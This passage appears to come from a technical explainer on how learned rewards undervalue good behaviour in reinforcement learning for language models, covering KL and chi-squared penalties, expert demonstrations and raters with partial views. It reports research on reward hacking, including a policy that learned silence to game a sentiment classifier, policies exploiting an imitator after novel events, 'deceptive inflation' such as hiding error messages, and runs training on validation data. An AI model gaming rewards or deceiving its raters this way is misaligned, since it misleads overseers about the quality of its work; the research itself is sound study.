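| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies had much better worst cases in most environments, but lower true returns than ORPO in three of the five. All the worst-case gains were negative, and a policy that copied the base would have a worst-case gain of zero, so by this criterion every trained policy was worse than its base. The max-min policies did beat their bases under the true rewards, but the theory doesn't guarantee those improvements.

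Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps. A second version requires every reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Policies trained this way had worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic with the proxy's features. The gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17 with the true reward's features, which include some that the proxy lacks.

An auditor can also use the weights in the worst reward to see where a policy is vulnerable. The worst reward for ORPO's pandemic policy put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, which the proxy omits. This works only if someone has already listed political cost as a possible feature.

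Choosing r remains a problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose control. They suggest starting with a moderate value when the real correlation is unknown.

### Chi-squared against KL

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence as behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. If a policy always does something that the base policy does with probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1.

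| Base probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to stop language models from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of preferences. They measure coverage by taking the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the base policy's, and averaging it over answers sampled from the policy. This average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the base policy, so penalising that divergence directly penalises poor coverage.

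They apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × ln(ratio) as an answer's implied score, where the ratio is the answer's new probability divided by its original one. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, uses β × (ratio + ln(ratio)) instead, which changes one line of code. With β = 0.1, for an answer to become 100 times more likely, its implied score must be only 0.46 higher than an unchanged answer's under DPO, but about 10.4 higher under the new formula. This means a small error in the preferences can no longer produce a huge change in probability.

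Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, as in the earlier results on pessimism. Guarantees for methods with a KL penalty generally require the data to cover all candidate policies. Adding a term to DPO that imitates the data doesn't remove this requirement, except under assumptions that language models don't satisfy. Huang and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For more general preferences, they prove that no method can rely on data that covers only a single policy.

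The stronger penalty also limits good rare answers. Suppose developers correct the redesign's score to 1.0, and the assistant starts from its usual mix with 2% redesigns. The best policy then redesigns 62% of the time with a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence, but 6% of the time with 0.1 times the chi-squared divergence. A weaker chi-squared penalty would allow more redesigns, but also more of any rare answer that the reward overestimates, because the penalty depends on how rare an answer is, and excellent answers can be as rare as exploits.

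The theorem also doesn't help if the raters undervalue redesigns. It compares policies by the reward behind the raters' preferences, so with enough data the method would learn to undervalue redesigns as the raters do.

### Better than the base, but how far from the ideal?

In the bug example, the original flawed reward has a correlation of 0.59 with the true reward over the starting mix. Training the assistant to patch every time raises the learned return by 0.91 standard deviations, with a divergence of 1.04. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound then guarantees an improvement of about 0.05 in true reward. The actual improvement is 0.29, so the bound is correct but conservative. The calculation does not show that the regret is still 0.4.

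The bound subtracts a penalty from the gain in learned reward, so it cannot certify any policy that the learned reward scores below the base policy, even when the reward undervalues that policy. For example, it could never certify a move to redesigns, which score 4 standard deviations below the starting average under the learned reward.

The experiments show how far from ideal a regularised policy can remain. Training on the true reward gives a rough reference point, though it isn't guaranteed to find the ideal policy. In glucose control, penalising chi-squared occupancy divergence achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in pandemic control it achieved only 11%. Both policies were better than their base policies, but without the true reward nobody could have told which one was close to ideal.

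Laidlaw and colleagues note that the trained policy's regret is at most the base policy's regret minus the certified improvement, so a base policy close to the ideal keeps the trained policy close to it too. Experts are the obvious choice of base policy, but the proxy reward then has to correlate with the true reward on expert behaviour.

In the bug example, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.79 for an expert who redesigns 80% of the time, patches 15% and special-cases 5%. The reward model looked reasonable on the assistant's own behaviour, but it ranks the expert's work almost backwards, and the theorem no longer applies.

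That reversal is itself a useful warning sign. To look for it, developers need to have careful judges assess a sample of expert work, then compare those assessments with the learned scores. The sample has to vary in quality, because the correlation is undefined for an expert who always redesigns.

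## KL penalties towards a reference model

Developers of language models rarely have an expert policy to use as a base. They normally use the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, which they call the *reference policy*, and penalise the trained policy for its KL divergence from it. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) × R(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(y) is the learned reward of answer y, π(y) is the trained policy's probability of giving that answer, and π_ref(y) is the reference policy's. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained policy's answers. With β = 0.1, each unit of divergence costs as much as 0.1 of reward.

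### The best policy under the penalty

The exact solution is the reweighting rule used earlier for the bug example, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves in a few lines. Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

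β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the best policy.

Dividing the probabilities of two answers a and b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The odds between two answers after training therefore depend only on their odds under the reference policy, the difference between their scores, and β.

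### Training as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer y, and the trained policy is the posterior.

In the bug example, the learned reward is 0.3 lower for the redesign than for the patch. With β = 0.1, the evidence favours the patch by a factor of e³, or about 20. On this reading, undervaluation is misleading evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight. Halving β squares the factor to about 400, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

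On the Bayesian reading, developers might also want a penalty even with a perfect reward, because without one the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They also distinguish between defining the wrong target distribution and using an algorithm that fails to reach the right one. If the reward model undervalues what an ideal policy would do, the target is wrong, and a better algorithm would only bring the policy closer to that wrong target.

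### The penalty in the bug example

Suppose the reference policy patches 90% of the time, special-cases the tests 9% and redesigns 1%. Developers could fine-tune it on demonstrations first, which might raise redesigns to 50%. The table gives the best policy for each reference policy when β = 0.1.

| Policy | Patch | Redesign | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 90% | 1% | 9% |
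| Trained on the learned reward | 96.4% | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| Trained with the redesign corrected to 1.0 | 60.8% | 36.9% | 2.2% |
| Reference tuned on demonstrations | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Trained on the learned reward | 94.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained with the redesign corrected to 1.0 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.01% |

With the original reference, training on the flawed reward cuts redesigns from one answer in 100 to about one in 1,900. Redesigns become the usual answer only when developers both correct the score and tune the reference on demonstrations. Redesigns start out too rare for a corrected score alone to make them the usual answer, and if developers only tune the reference, the flawed reward still cuts the odds of a redesign against a patch by a factor of 20.

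The penalty limits the damage. An answer that scores Δ below the best one keeps at least exp(−Δ/β) of its reference probability, which is about 5% for the redesign. Without a penalty, fully maximizing the reward would reduce that probability to zero. But the penalty doesn't correct the score, so the flawed reward still determines which way the policy moves.

Tuning the reference on demonstrations also makes the error easier to see. Training on the flawed reward lowers the tuned reference's average true reward from 0.79 to 0.62. With the original reference, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.58, so nothing looks wrong. Developers can therefore compare a demonstration-tuned model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and look for good kinds of answer that have become rare.

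### Choosing β

A stronger penalty protects undervalued behaviour but also holds back good behaviour that the reward scores correctly. The next table shows the share of redesigns in two of the cases above as β changes.

| β | Tuned reference, flawed reward | Original reference, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 97% |

No value of β works well in both columns. Developers want a large β if the reward is wrong about redesigns and a small one if the reference model rarely redesigns. They can't tell which they need without knowing whether the reward undervalues redesigns, which is what they were trying to find out.

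*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about overvaluation, arguing that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction, and that a larger β gives up exploration in exchange for safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already cited an early finding that, at the same KL distance from the reference, explicit KL penalties increased the learned reward but not the true reward.

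### The cost of rare good behaviour

If a policy always does something that the reference model does with probability p, its KL penalty is β × ln(1/p). For redesigns, with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. Even with the corrected reward, always redesigning scores 1.0 − 0.46 = 0.54 under the penalised objective, while always patching scores 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59. A mixture of the two scores higher than either, which is why training stops at 37% redesigns.

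For the policy to produce redesigns more often than patches, the reward for redesigns must exceed the reward for patches by more than β times the logarithm of the reference model's odds against redesigns. Here that threshold is 0.1 × ln(90) = 0.45, slightly more than the true difference of 0.4. Behaviour that the reference model produces less than once in 22,000 answers incurs a penalty of more than 1.0, which is the whole range of the reward in this example.

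These figures describe the best policy, which training may not find. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how rare good behaviour spreads. They trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is usually the better choice. They then applied GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the group provides no training signal.

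A run generally learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. The best predictor of whether it learned was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, calculated from the model before training. With about 10 such groups, a run had a one-in-ten chance of learning; with 35, the chance was even, and with 80 it was nine in ten. When the pretraining data showed the switch in at most one in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch rarer. With the switch at one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times more training.

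The reward in these experiments was correct, and the standard runs had no KL penalty. A strong penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. The exact thresholds probably apply only to this puzzle world, whose largest model had 85 million parameters. But the results agree with Shang and colleagues' proof that the scores of very unlikely answers have almost no effect on training.

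### Checking coverage with demonstrations

Developers can use demonstrations to check in advance whether a reference policy covers expert behaviour. The simplest way is to sum the log-probabilities that the reference assigns to each demonstration's tokens. A very low total could mean that the KL penalty will keep the policy away from similar behaviour, even if the reward model values it correctly.

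A demonstration's raw log-probability under the reference model is misleading because it measures the probability of one exact text. A 300-token redesign whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 has a total of −300. At β = 0.1, a policy that always produced that exact text would incur a penalty of 30. But the policy only needs to produce some text that describes a good redesign, so the relevant quantity is the combined probability of all such texts, and there may be an enormous number of them. One demonstration's log-probability is only a lower bound on the logarithm of that total, usually a very loose one.

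Length makes the problem worse, since a 600-token redesign would score about −600 even if the reference model were just as likely to attempt a redesign. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect but can hide a single unlikely word that turns the response into a redesign. Suppose the reference gives that word a probability of 1%. The word adds −4.6 to the total but lowers the average over 300 tokens by only about 0.015.

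Per-token averages are not fully comparable across lengths either. In Rita and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the average log-probability of the starting model's own text fell as the text got longer, but the average for human passages did not. A high average also does not indicate quality, since their policy's repetitive text averaged −0.19 per token over 300 tokens.

Phrasing has a similar effect. An expert who uses unusual terminology or a terse style will get a low log-probability for a plan that the reference often proposes in other words. Developers can reduce these distortions in several ways:

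- Score the same demonstration under two candidate references. Its length and wording are then the same in both cases, although fine-tuning may have taught one of them the expert's wording as well as the expert's choices.
- Rescore the demonstration after rewriting it in the reference policy's style, as in the test of learned scores.
- Look at the individual tokens with the lowest log-probabilities, and check whether they mark a decision or only an unusual word.
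- Sample several hundred answers from the reference and count how many take the expert's approach.

The last method gives the p in β × ln(1/p) directly, so it is best when the approach is common enough to show up in the sample. Log-probabilities are more useful for rarer behaviour, which might not appear even in thousands of samples.

### Cloning the reference from experts

If the reference model covers expert behaviour poorly, developers can train a better one on the demonstrations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses this approach, which uses behaviour cloning to train a reference policy on expert trajectories, then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards that policy.

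The main guarantee has a short proof. The expert's own policy is one of the options that training could choose. If training comes within ε of the best penalised return, the trained policy's penalised return is at most ε below the expert's. Dropping the trained policy's own penalty can only raise its side of the comparison, so

T(trained) ≥ T(expert) − β × KL(expert‖clone) − ε

Regret is therefore at most the expert's shortfall, plus the optimisation error ε, plus β times the divergence between the expert and the clone. The paper proves that this divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so more demonstrations allow a stronger penalty, which makes the best policy easier to find.

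For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of practice episodes needed to come within ε of the ideal policy is at most about

H⁶S³A² / (N × ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms, provided the expert is within ε/2 of ideal. Without demonstrations, the known bounds also grow as 1/ε² but have no N to divide by, so doubling the demonstrations halves the practice needed under this bound.

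That result assumes training uses the true reward. With a flawed reward, the same argument shows only that the trained policy's return under the *learned* reward will not be much lower than the expert's. If the reward model undervalues the expert, this bound is easy to satisfy. In the bug example, any policy that patches satisfies it.

The paper also covers a form of RLHF that samples pairs of trajectories from the clone, collects preferences between them, estimates a reward and trains a policy with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The bound on practice has the same form, given enough demonstrations and preferences. But the proof assumes that preferences depend on the true reward, so it covers estimation errors but not raters who consistently underrate redesigns. The paper also notes that if the expert always takes the same action in each state, the number of demonstrations required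 already makes the clone nearly as good as the guarantee promises. Reinforcement learning would then add little.

A cloned reference can still outweigh a bad reward if there are enough demonstrations of the same situation. For small problems, the paper's clone adds one to each action's count before calculating probabilities. If all 20 demonstrations are redesigns, the clone redesigns with probability 21/23, or 91%, and gives the patch and special-casing 4.3% each. Training on the flawed reward with β = 0.1 cuts redesigns to 43%. With about 250 demonstrations, the same training would leave redesigns at 90%. Few prompts will have that many demonstrations, so in practice the result depends on how well the clone generalises from similar prompts.

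### Staying close to an imitator

A clone always gives some probability to things the expert would never do. In the example with 20 redesigns, the expert never special-cases the tests, but the clone does so 4.3% of the time. A policy that always special-cases has an infinite divergence from the expert but a divergence of only ln(23) ≈ 3.1 from the clone, so its KL penalty towards the clone is 0.31 at β = 0.1.

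Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap is a serious weakness of KL penalties. Imitation learning makes KL(expert‖clone) small, and the penalty keeps KL(trained‖clone) small. Together they still don't limit KL(trained‖expert), because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the expert, with more weight on simpler ones. Any hypothesis that fits the data so far can be modified to predict that the expert will pursue maximum reward once some new event happens. The modified hypothesis fits the data equally well because the event has never happened. If describing the change takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the modified hypothesis at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the original.

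A trained policy can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching. The switch adds at most 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 to the divergence, and only once. At β = 0.1 the penalty is at most 1.39, so a switch that raised reward by 0.1 on every later step would make up for it after 14 steps. More training data helps very little, because the imitator will always encounter new events that are simple to describe.

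Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total KL divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20, rather than penalizing it. The policy learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and the sentiment classifier scored this as neutral, which was enough reward to make silence a good strategy.

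A KL limit of 10 allows behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would respond to "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The policy used much of its KL limit on the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time with a limit of 10 and 89% with a limit of 20. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silent replies were at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per token is little reassurance.

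The experiment only partly supports the theory, because Mixtral is not the idealised imitator and the policy did not wait for an unusual event. The researchers also left out one of the four runs with a limit of 10 because it had not learned to earn much reward. They suggest that the mechanism helps explain the reward over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured earlier.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the expert gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis has the expert redesigning 80% of the time, patching 15% and special-casing 5%, and another has 60%, 40% and 0%. The imitator would redesign 60% of the time, patch 15%, never special-case, and ask for help 25% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator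 is also close to the expert. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a large model, and it would rule out improvements that the expert would never make.

### How developers use the penalty now

The current use of KL penalties depends largely on where the reward comes from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a KL penalty as typical when the reward model was trained on human preferences, with the supervised fine-tuned model as a common reference. The reward model scores the finished answer, while the penalty applies to each token.

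Developers often drop the penalty when training reasoning models, which learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Its model scored 50 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 for basic GRPO, but the paper does not isolate how much of the gain came from removing the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission "a common practice" and reports that it did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training.

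Even without a KL penalty, rare behaviour can be slow to spread, because many algorithms also use *clipping*, which limits how much an action's probability can change in one round of updates. *DAPO* notes that with the usual limit of 20%, an action with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% is effectively unrestricted. It therefore raises the upper limit to 28%. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, not with the original reference, so it slows the spread of redesigns but doesn't determine how common they eventually become.

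Some recent work finds a small KL penalty useful. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learning to write database queries without a KL penalty lost most of the variety in its output within 40 steps, and its accuracy then levelled off. A small penalty that faded during training kept the model exploring for longer, and its accuracy continued to improve. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a small penalty only moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose rewards did not come from an external checker.

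Even when developers include a penalty, it may not be the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that GRPO's usual KL term pushes the policy in a direction that is wrong on average. Training therefore does not optimise the intended objective, and the closed-form solution may not describe the trained policy. Subtracting the log-probability ratio from the reward avoids this bias when the policy trains on its own fresh answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and β = 0.05, this version scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. Smaller values of β gave higher scores, but the reward came from an accurate answer checker, so this is weak evidence about how strong the penalty should be when the reward is flawed.

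Checkers can also undervalue good work, as *TinyV* found with correct answers in unexpected formats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β = 0, the objective does not refer to the base model. A reference tuned on demonstrations then only determines where training starts. If a checker rejects every redesign, nothing in the objective preserves redesigns, even if they made up half of the model's initial answers.

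## When the expert falls short of the ideal policy

Tuning a reference model on demonstrations relies on experts behaving roughly as an ideal policy would, and so does every test that scores, ranks or matches demonstrations. Experts can depart from the ideal in four ways, and each misleads an auditor differently.

Experts make mistakes. If an expert over-engineers a fix, a low score is correct, and raising it would make the reward model worse.

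Expert demonstrations also tend to show only one of many good strategies. Suppose redesigning a component and replacing it with a standard library would work equally well. If all the demonstrators choose the redesign, the reward model can undervalue the library and no demonstration will reveal the error.

Other good strategies are beyond the experts' abilities. A coding assistant might be able to try 500 versions of a fix in an hour and keep the best. An ideal policy might do this routinely, but no expert will demonstrate it.

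Finally, experts avoid some situations that the system will meet. A careful engineer backs up a database before changing it, so they never have to repair one without a backup. An assistant that forgets the backup will need that skill. Ordinary demonstrations won't cover a state that experts never reach, so developers have to give the expert a database that the assistant has already damaged and record the repair. An ideal policy that starts from the intact database would never reach the damaged state either, so the regret identity gives that state no weight. Auditors should therefore treat the repair as a separate task with its own starting point.

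### Allowing for a known shortfall

Developers sometimes know roughly how far an expert falls short. If every attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, an expert who succeeds 85% of the time is at most 15 percentage points below ideal. If a colleague succeeds on 90% of the same tasks, the expert is also at least 5 percentage points below ideal.

Lazzati and colleagues build such a range into the compatibility test. Let g be the best return achievable under the candidate reward minus the expert's return, and suppose the expert's true shortfall lies between m and M. Non-compatibility is then the distance from g to that range:

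- m − g if g is below m
- 0 if g is between m and M
- g − M if g is above M

The earlier expert redesigns half the time and patches the other half, so they average 0.2 less true reward than the ideal policy. A correct reward therefore gives g = 0.2, and a test that assumed an ideal expert and allowed g to be at most 0.1 would reject it. If the developers know that the expert falls short by 0.1 to 0.3, the correct reward has a non-compatibility of 0 and passes.

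The flawed reward from the bug example also passes. It gives redesigns 0.3 and patches 0.6, so the expert averages 0.45 and g is 0.15. The test that assumes an ideal expert would rate the flawed reward above the correct one, because the flawed reward gives the expert's patches a higher score than redesigns. Scoring redesigns and patches separately would reveal this ranking, but the auditor would still need other evidence that redesigns are better.

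The lower limit helps catch a reward that gives every answer the same score, which would otherwise pass with g = 0. With m = 0.1, this constant reward has a non-compatibility of 0.1, because under a correct reward some policy would do better than this expert.

The adjustment does not require more data, since an error in estimating g changes the distance to the range by at most the size of that error. But m and M have to be on the reward model's scale. For a reward model trained on comparisons, someone has to work out what difference in score corresponds to a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate.

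A shortfall also weakens what a gap between the trained policy's score and the expert's score can prove. If the expert falls s short of the ideal policy, and undervaluation now refers to the expert's own behaviour, the earlier equation becomes

undervaluation + overvaluation = regret + gap − s

If the expert falls short of the ideal policy by s, the two errors must add up to at least gap − s. In the original bug example the gap is 0.3, so if the expert might be 0.3 below ideal, a correct reward could produce the whole gap.

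### Experts of unequal skill

Less skilled experts can supply information that the best ones cannot, such as how much worse a patch is than a redesign. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) adds demonstrators who fall short of the best expert by at most a known amount, ξ, which can differ for each demonstrator. A reward is feasible only if the best expert is optimal under it and every other expert performs within their ξ of the best expert from every starting state.

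Suppose a redesign is worth 1, and the developers know that a junior engineer who always patches is at most 0.5 worse than the redesigner. Every feasible reward must then give the patch a value between 0.5 and 1. This excludes the widest-margin reward described earlier, which gave patches 0, the same as special-casing the tests. The bound doesn't narrow the possible values of special-casing, because neither engineer does it.

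In general, if only the lesser expert takes some action, the loss from taking it can be at most

ξ / (discounted number of visits to the state × probability of the action there)

If the junior engineer patches only 10% of the time in a one-step task, a ξ of 0.5 limits the loss only to 5, which is no constraint when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a ξ of 0.05, the limit is 0.5 again. Extra experts therefore help most when they often act differently from the best expert but do nearly as well, and they add nothing when they copy that expert.

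Narrowing the set of rewards in this way takes more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as with one expert, and can be much harder when the lesser experts act unpredictably, because each of their actions then appears rarely. Their results are theoretical and cover small environments.

The more serious limitation for an auditor is that one expert has to be optimal. If the best available expert always patches, the feasible rewards can still favour patches even if the auditor adds weaker experts. When no expert is optimal, an auditor could apply the range test to each expert separately and keep only the rewards that pass for every expert.

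### Estimating expertise

Developers often don't know how skilled each demonstrator is. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that when each demonstrator supplies the same number of demonstrations, the resulting policy does only as well as the average demonstrator.

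Their method, IRLEED, estimates each person's skill together with the reward. It gives demonstrator i a bias εᵢ, which is the difference between the reward this person pursues and the true one, and a precision βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person picks what looks best to them. For a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(βᵢ × (R(action) + εᵢ(action)))

Suppose two engineers both know that a redesign is worth 0.4 more than a patch. One has a precision of 10 and redesigns 98% of the time, while the other has a precision of 1 and redesigns 60% of the time. A method that pools their work treats them as one engineer who redesigns 79% of the time. IRLEED can model both engineers with the same reward but different precisions, and it gives the more precise engineer more weight when it updates the reward.

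The same choices have other explanations, though. The second engineer could have a precision of 10 and a bias of 0.36 towards patches, which would also produce 60% redesigns. In the extreme case, the shared reward could be zero and personal bias could explain all the choices. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases. But when all the demonstrators share a bias, putting it into the shared reward incurs a smaller penalty than repeating it for each person. If a company rule makes every engineer patch before a release, IRLEED will probably infer that patches are good.

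In a simulated grid world, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL, across 121 combinations of demonstrator precision and bias. Its advantage was clearest when demonstrators were consistent but biased. The simulated demonstrators matched IRLEED's assumptions exactly, so real ones would be a harder test. In the game Lunar Lander, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 for the same method without the estimates of skill.

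Better policies do not prove that the inferred reward is accurate. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the reward itself only in the grid world, and they give no guarantee that it is more accurate than the reward from standard methods. An auditor could reasonably use the skill estimates to decide whose demonstrations to read first, but should be wary of treating the inferred reward as correct.

### When the system is better than the experts

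On some tasks, AI systems now outperform the people who would demonstrate them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning research problems. The models only described the experiments and a coding agent ran them, so programming skill was not being tested. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each task and up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

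Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The figure is an average over seven tasks, because the model refused the eighth, and the model may not have beaten the baseline on every one. The researchers also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much real research lacks.

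Demonstrations from experts who fall short of the ideal can still show whether a reward model undervalues competent work. The model should score expert attempts above clearly worse ones, such as the deliberately weak solution that Jaffe and Sherburn made for each task. But it should also score the policy above the experts if the policy is better. If the policy's work is worth 1.3 and the experts' work is worth 1.0, the correct gap is 0.3, and a gap of zero would be a sign of error.

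Expert demonstrations cannot show whether the reward model recognises work that is better than the experts'. Suppose the experts' fix is worth 1.0, and two reward models score everything up to that level correctly. For a better fix worth 1.3, one model gives a score of 1.3 and the other gives 0.9. Both would pass every test that uses the experts' work, but training on the second would stop at the experts' level because it scores the better fix below theirs.

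Jaffe and Sherburn had a similar problem with their measurements. Once a model beats the experts' best score, its efficiency depends only on how quickly it reached that score, so further improvement doesn't change it. They therefore added GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points and compared each model with the reference closest to it in release date. Auditors of reward models could likewise collect demonstrations slightly better than the current policy's output.

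### Stronger models and past successes

A stronger model is an obvious source of such demonstrations because it can start from any state that developers choose and may cost much less than an expert. In *TasteVal*, a run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a human run.

The stronger model's developers may have trained it with a similar reward model. If both reward models undervalue redesigns, the stronger model will also patch instead of redesigning, though more skilfully, and the test will miss the error. A model from a different developer, or one trained mainly on checked results, is less likely to share the error. Its work still needs checking, since a model that is stronger overall may not be stronger at this task.

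Developers can also choose demonstrations by their results, collecting many attempts and keeping the successful ones. This can uncover good behaviour that no recognised expert would have proposed, as long as somebody tried it.

However, an archive of only successes is misleading. Suppose 100 teams try a gamble that works 10% of the time and 20 teams use a method that works 90% of the time. The successes will include 10 gambles and 18 uses of the reliable method, so more than a third of the demonstrations show a poor choice. Keeping the failures too solves this, because the auditor can then compare success rates.

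The successes also have to be genuine. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to search the full record of each run for scores obtained by breaking the rules, then confirmed the flagged cases by hand and discarded them. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which occurred in a third of the invalid submissions. A low score from the reward model is correct for such a run, however good the final result looks.

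In some fields, the only available record is of other people's decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, fine-tuned language models on journals' publication decisions. On management research pitches from four tiers of quality, eleven frontier models barely beat chance, while the fine-tuned models showed judgement that those models and human experts lacked. Publication records are plentiful, but acceptance shows that editors liked a study, which is weaker evidence than a verified result. If editors undervalue some kind of work, a reward model that also undervalues it can still pass a test against their decisions.

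### Raters who see only part of the work

When a reward model scores an expert low, asking other people whether the expert deserved it may not settle the question, because the model may have learned the low score from people with the same limited view. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues analyse raters who see only part of what happened. Such a rater considers everything that could have happened, given what they saw, and scores it by the average value of those possibilities.

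Suppose a reviewer sees only that a change touches twelve files, and knows that half of such changes are excellent redesigns worth 1.0 and half are needless rewrites worth 0. The reviewer sensibly gives them all 0.5, and gives 0.6 to a patch that is easy to check. The 0.5 score underestimates every excellent redesign by 0.5 and overestimates every needless rewrite by the same amount. Adding more reviewers with the same information would not help, since they would give the same scores.

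Lang and colleagues also work out how training on such ratings affects a policy. A policy's average rating equals its true return, plus its average overestimation, minus its average underestimation. Suppose the policy with the best ratings doesn't have the best true return, and the ideal policy doesn't have the best ratings. Then the policy with the best ratings has a higher rating but a lower true return than the ideal policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

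Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for an increase in overestimation that comes with better ratings, such as when a fix hides an error message so that the program looks healthy. *Overjustification* means giving up real value to make good work more visible. For example, an assistant might delay a redesign to prepare benchmarks and diagrams for the reviewer. The delay reduces the redesign's true value from 1.0 to 0.9, but the reviewer can now see that value and rates it 0.9. It therefore beats the same redesign done without the benchmarks and diagrams, which is still rated 0.5.

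This disadvantages an expert who works quietly relative to a policy trained to impress raters. Before accepting a low rating, auditors should show the raters what the expert could see at the time and any later history of the code.

### Settling a disagreement

The most reliable way to settle a disagreement is to try both pieces of work and compare the results. When that is impossible, people have to judge, which may be surprisingly difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

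| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, but it made strong confidence a better sign that other researchers would agree. The samples are small, and the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Requiring a difference of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons.

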